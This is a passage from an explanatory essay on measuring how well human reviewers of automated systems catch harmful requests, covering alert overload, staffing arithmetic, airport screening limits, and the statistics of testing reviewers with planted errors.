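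The EDPS says operators should not face more information or alerts than they can handle. If someone misses a critical alert, it wants the organisation to ask why there were so many alerts before asking why that person failed. It also says staff should be able to override the system without fearing the consequences, and their training should include examples of the system's failures.

This advice is sensible but contains no figures, though an organisation can calculate its own. If a loan officer needs five minutes for each application and can review carefully for six hours a day, she can handle 72. A bank that receives 400 a day needs between five and six officers, or it must send them fewer applications. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU does set a limit for airport security officers, who may look at X-ray images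 for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over longer periods.

### Measuring a catch rate

An organisation can measure how well its own check works by planting errors, as airports do. It sends reviewers harmful requests that look real, makes sure that nothing happens if they approve one, and counts how many they stop.

A test with few planted errors can misjudge a reviewer by chance. Suppose a company wants to know whether a reviewer catches 50 per cent or 80 per cent of harmful actions. The table shows how often the company would reach the wrong conclusion with different numbers of planted errors, if each is an independent trial.

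| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance that a 50% reviewer passes | Chance that an 80% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 3% |

Ten planted cases are too few for a decision about somebody's job, 20 are tolerable and 30 are fairly safe. Smaller differences between reviewers need many more. It takes about 200 to distinguish, with the same reliability, a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of planted cases from one who catches 80 per cent. Buser and colleagues found that ranking officers reliably enough to order one to retrain took 214 planted images on average. An officer at the airport they studied would have to inspect about 7,400 bags to see that many.

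If one request in 100 is a planted error, a reviewer who answers 50 requests a day will take 60 working days to see 30 of them. A team of ten such reviewers will see 30 in six days, but the result will describe only the team as a whole. To find out whether a new measure has raised the team's catch rate from 50 to 80 per cent, the company would need about 40 planted errors before the change and 40 after it.

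The company should also count the harmless requests that reviewers refuse, since otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. It should record how long each review takes and how often people override the system. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer for more complicated requests. These records are easy to collect and can give an early warning, but they are ambiguous by themselves because an expert may be quick. If the company sets a minimum review time, some people will leave the window open and do something else.

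Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is surveillance of employees, and that an employer could use it for other purposes. They propose that a missed test should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Tests also cover only the mistakes someone thought to plant, so a company would do well to base some tests on its own near misses and to replace tests before staff learn to recognise them.

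Tests with planted errors would be more useful if reviewers could flag a concern without stopping the action. The company could then estimate separately the share of errors reviewers notice (*d*) and the share of noticed errors they stop (*s*). Suppose one team flags 24 of 30 planted errors but stops only 15, while another flags 15 and stops them all. Both teams have a catch rate of 50 per cent. Better information could in principle raise the second team's rate to 100 per cent, but the first team's would reach only about 63 per cent, because that team lets through three in eight of the errors it notices.
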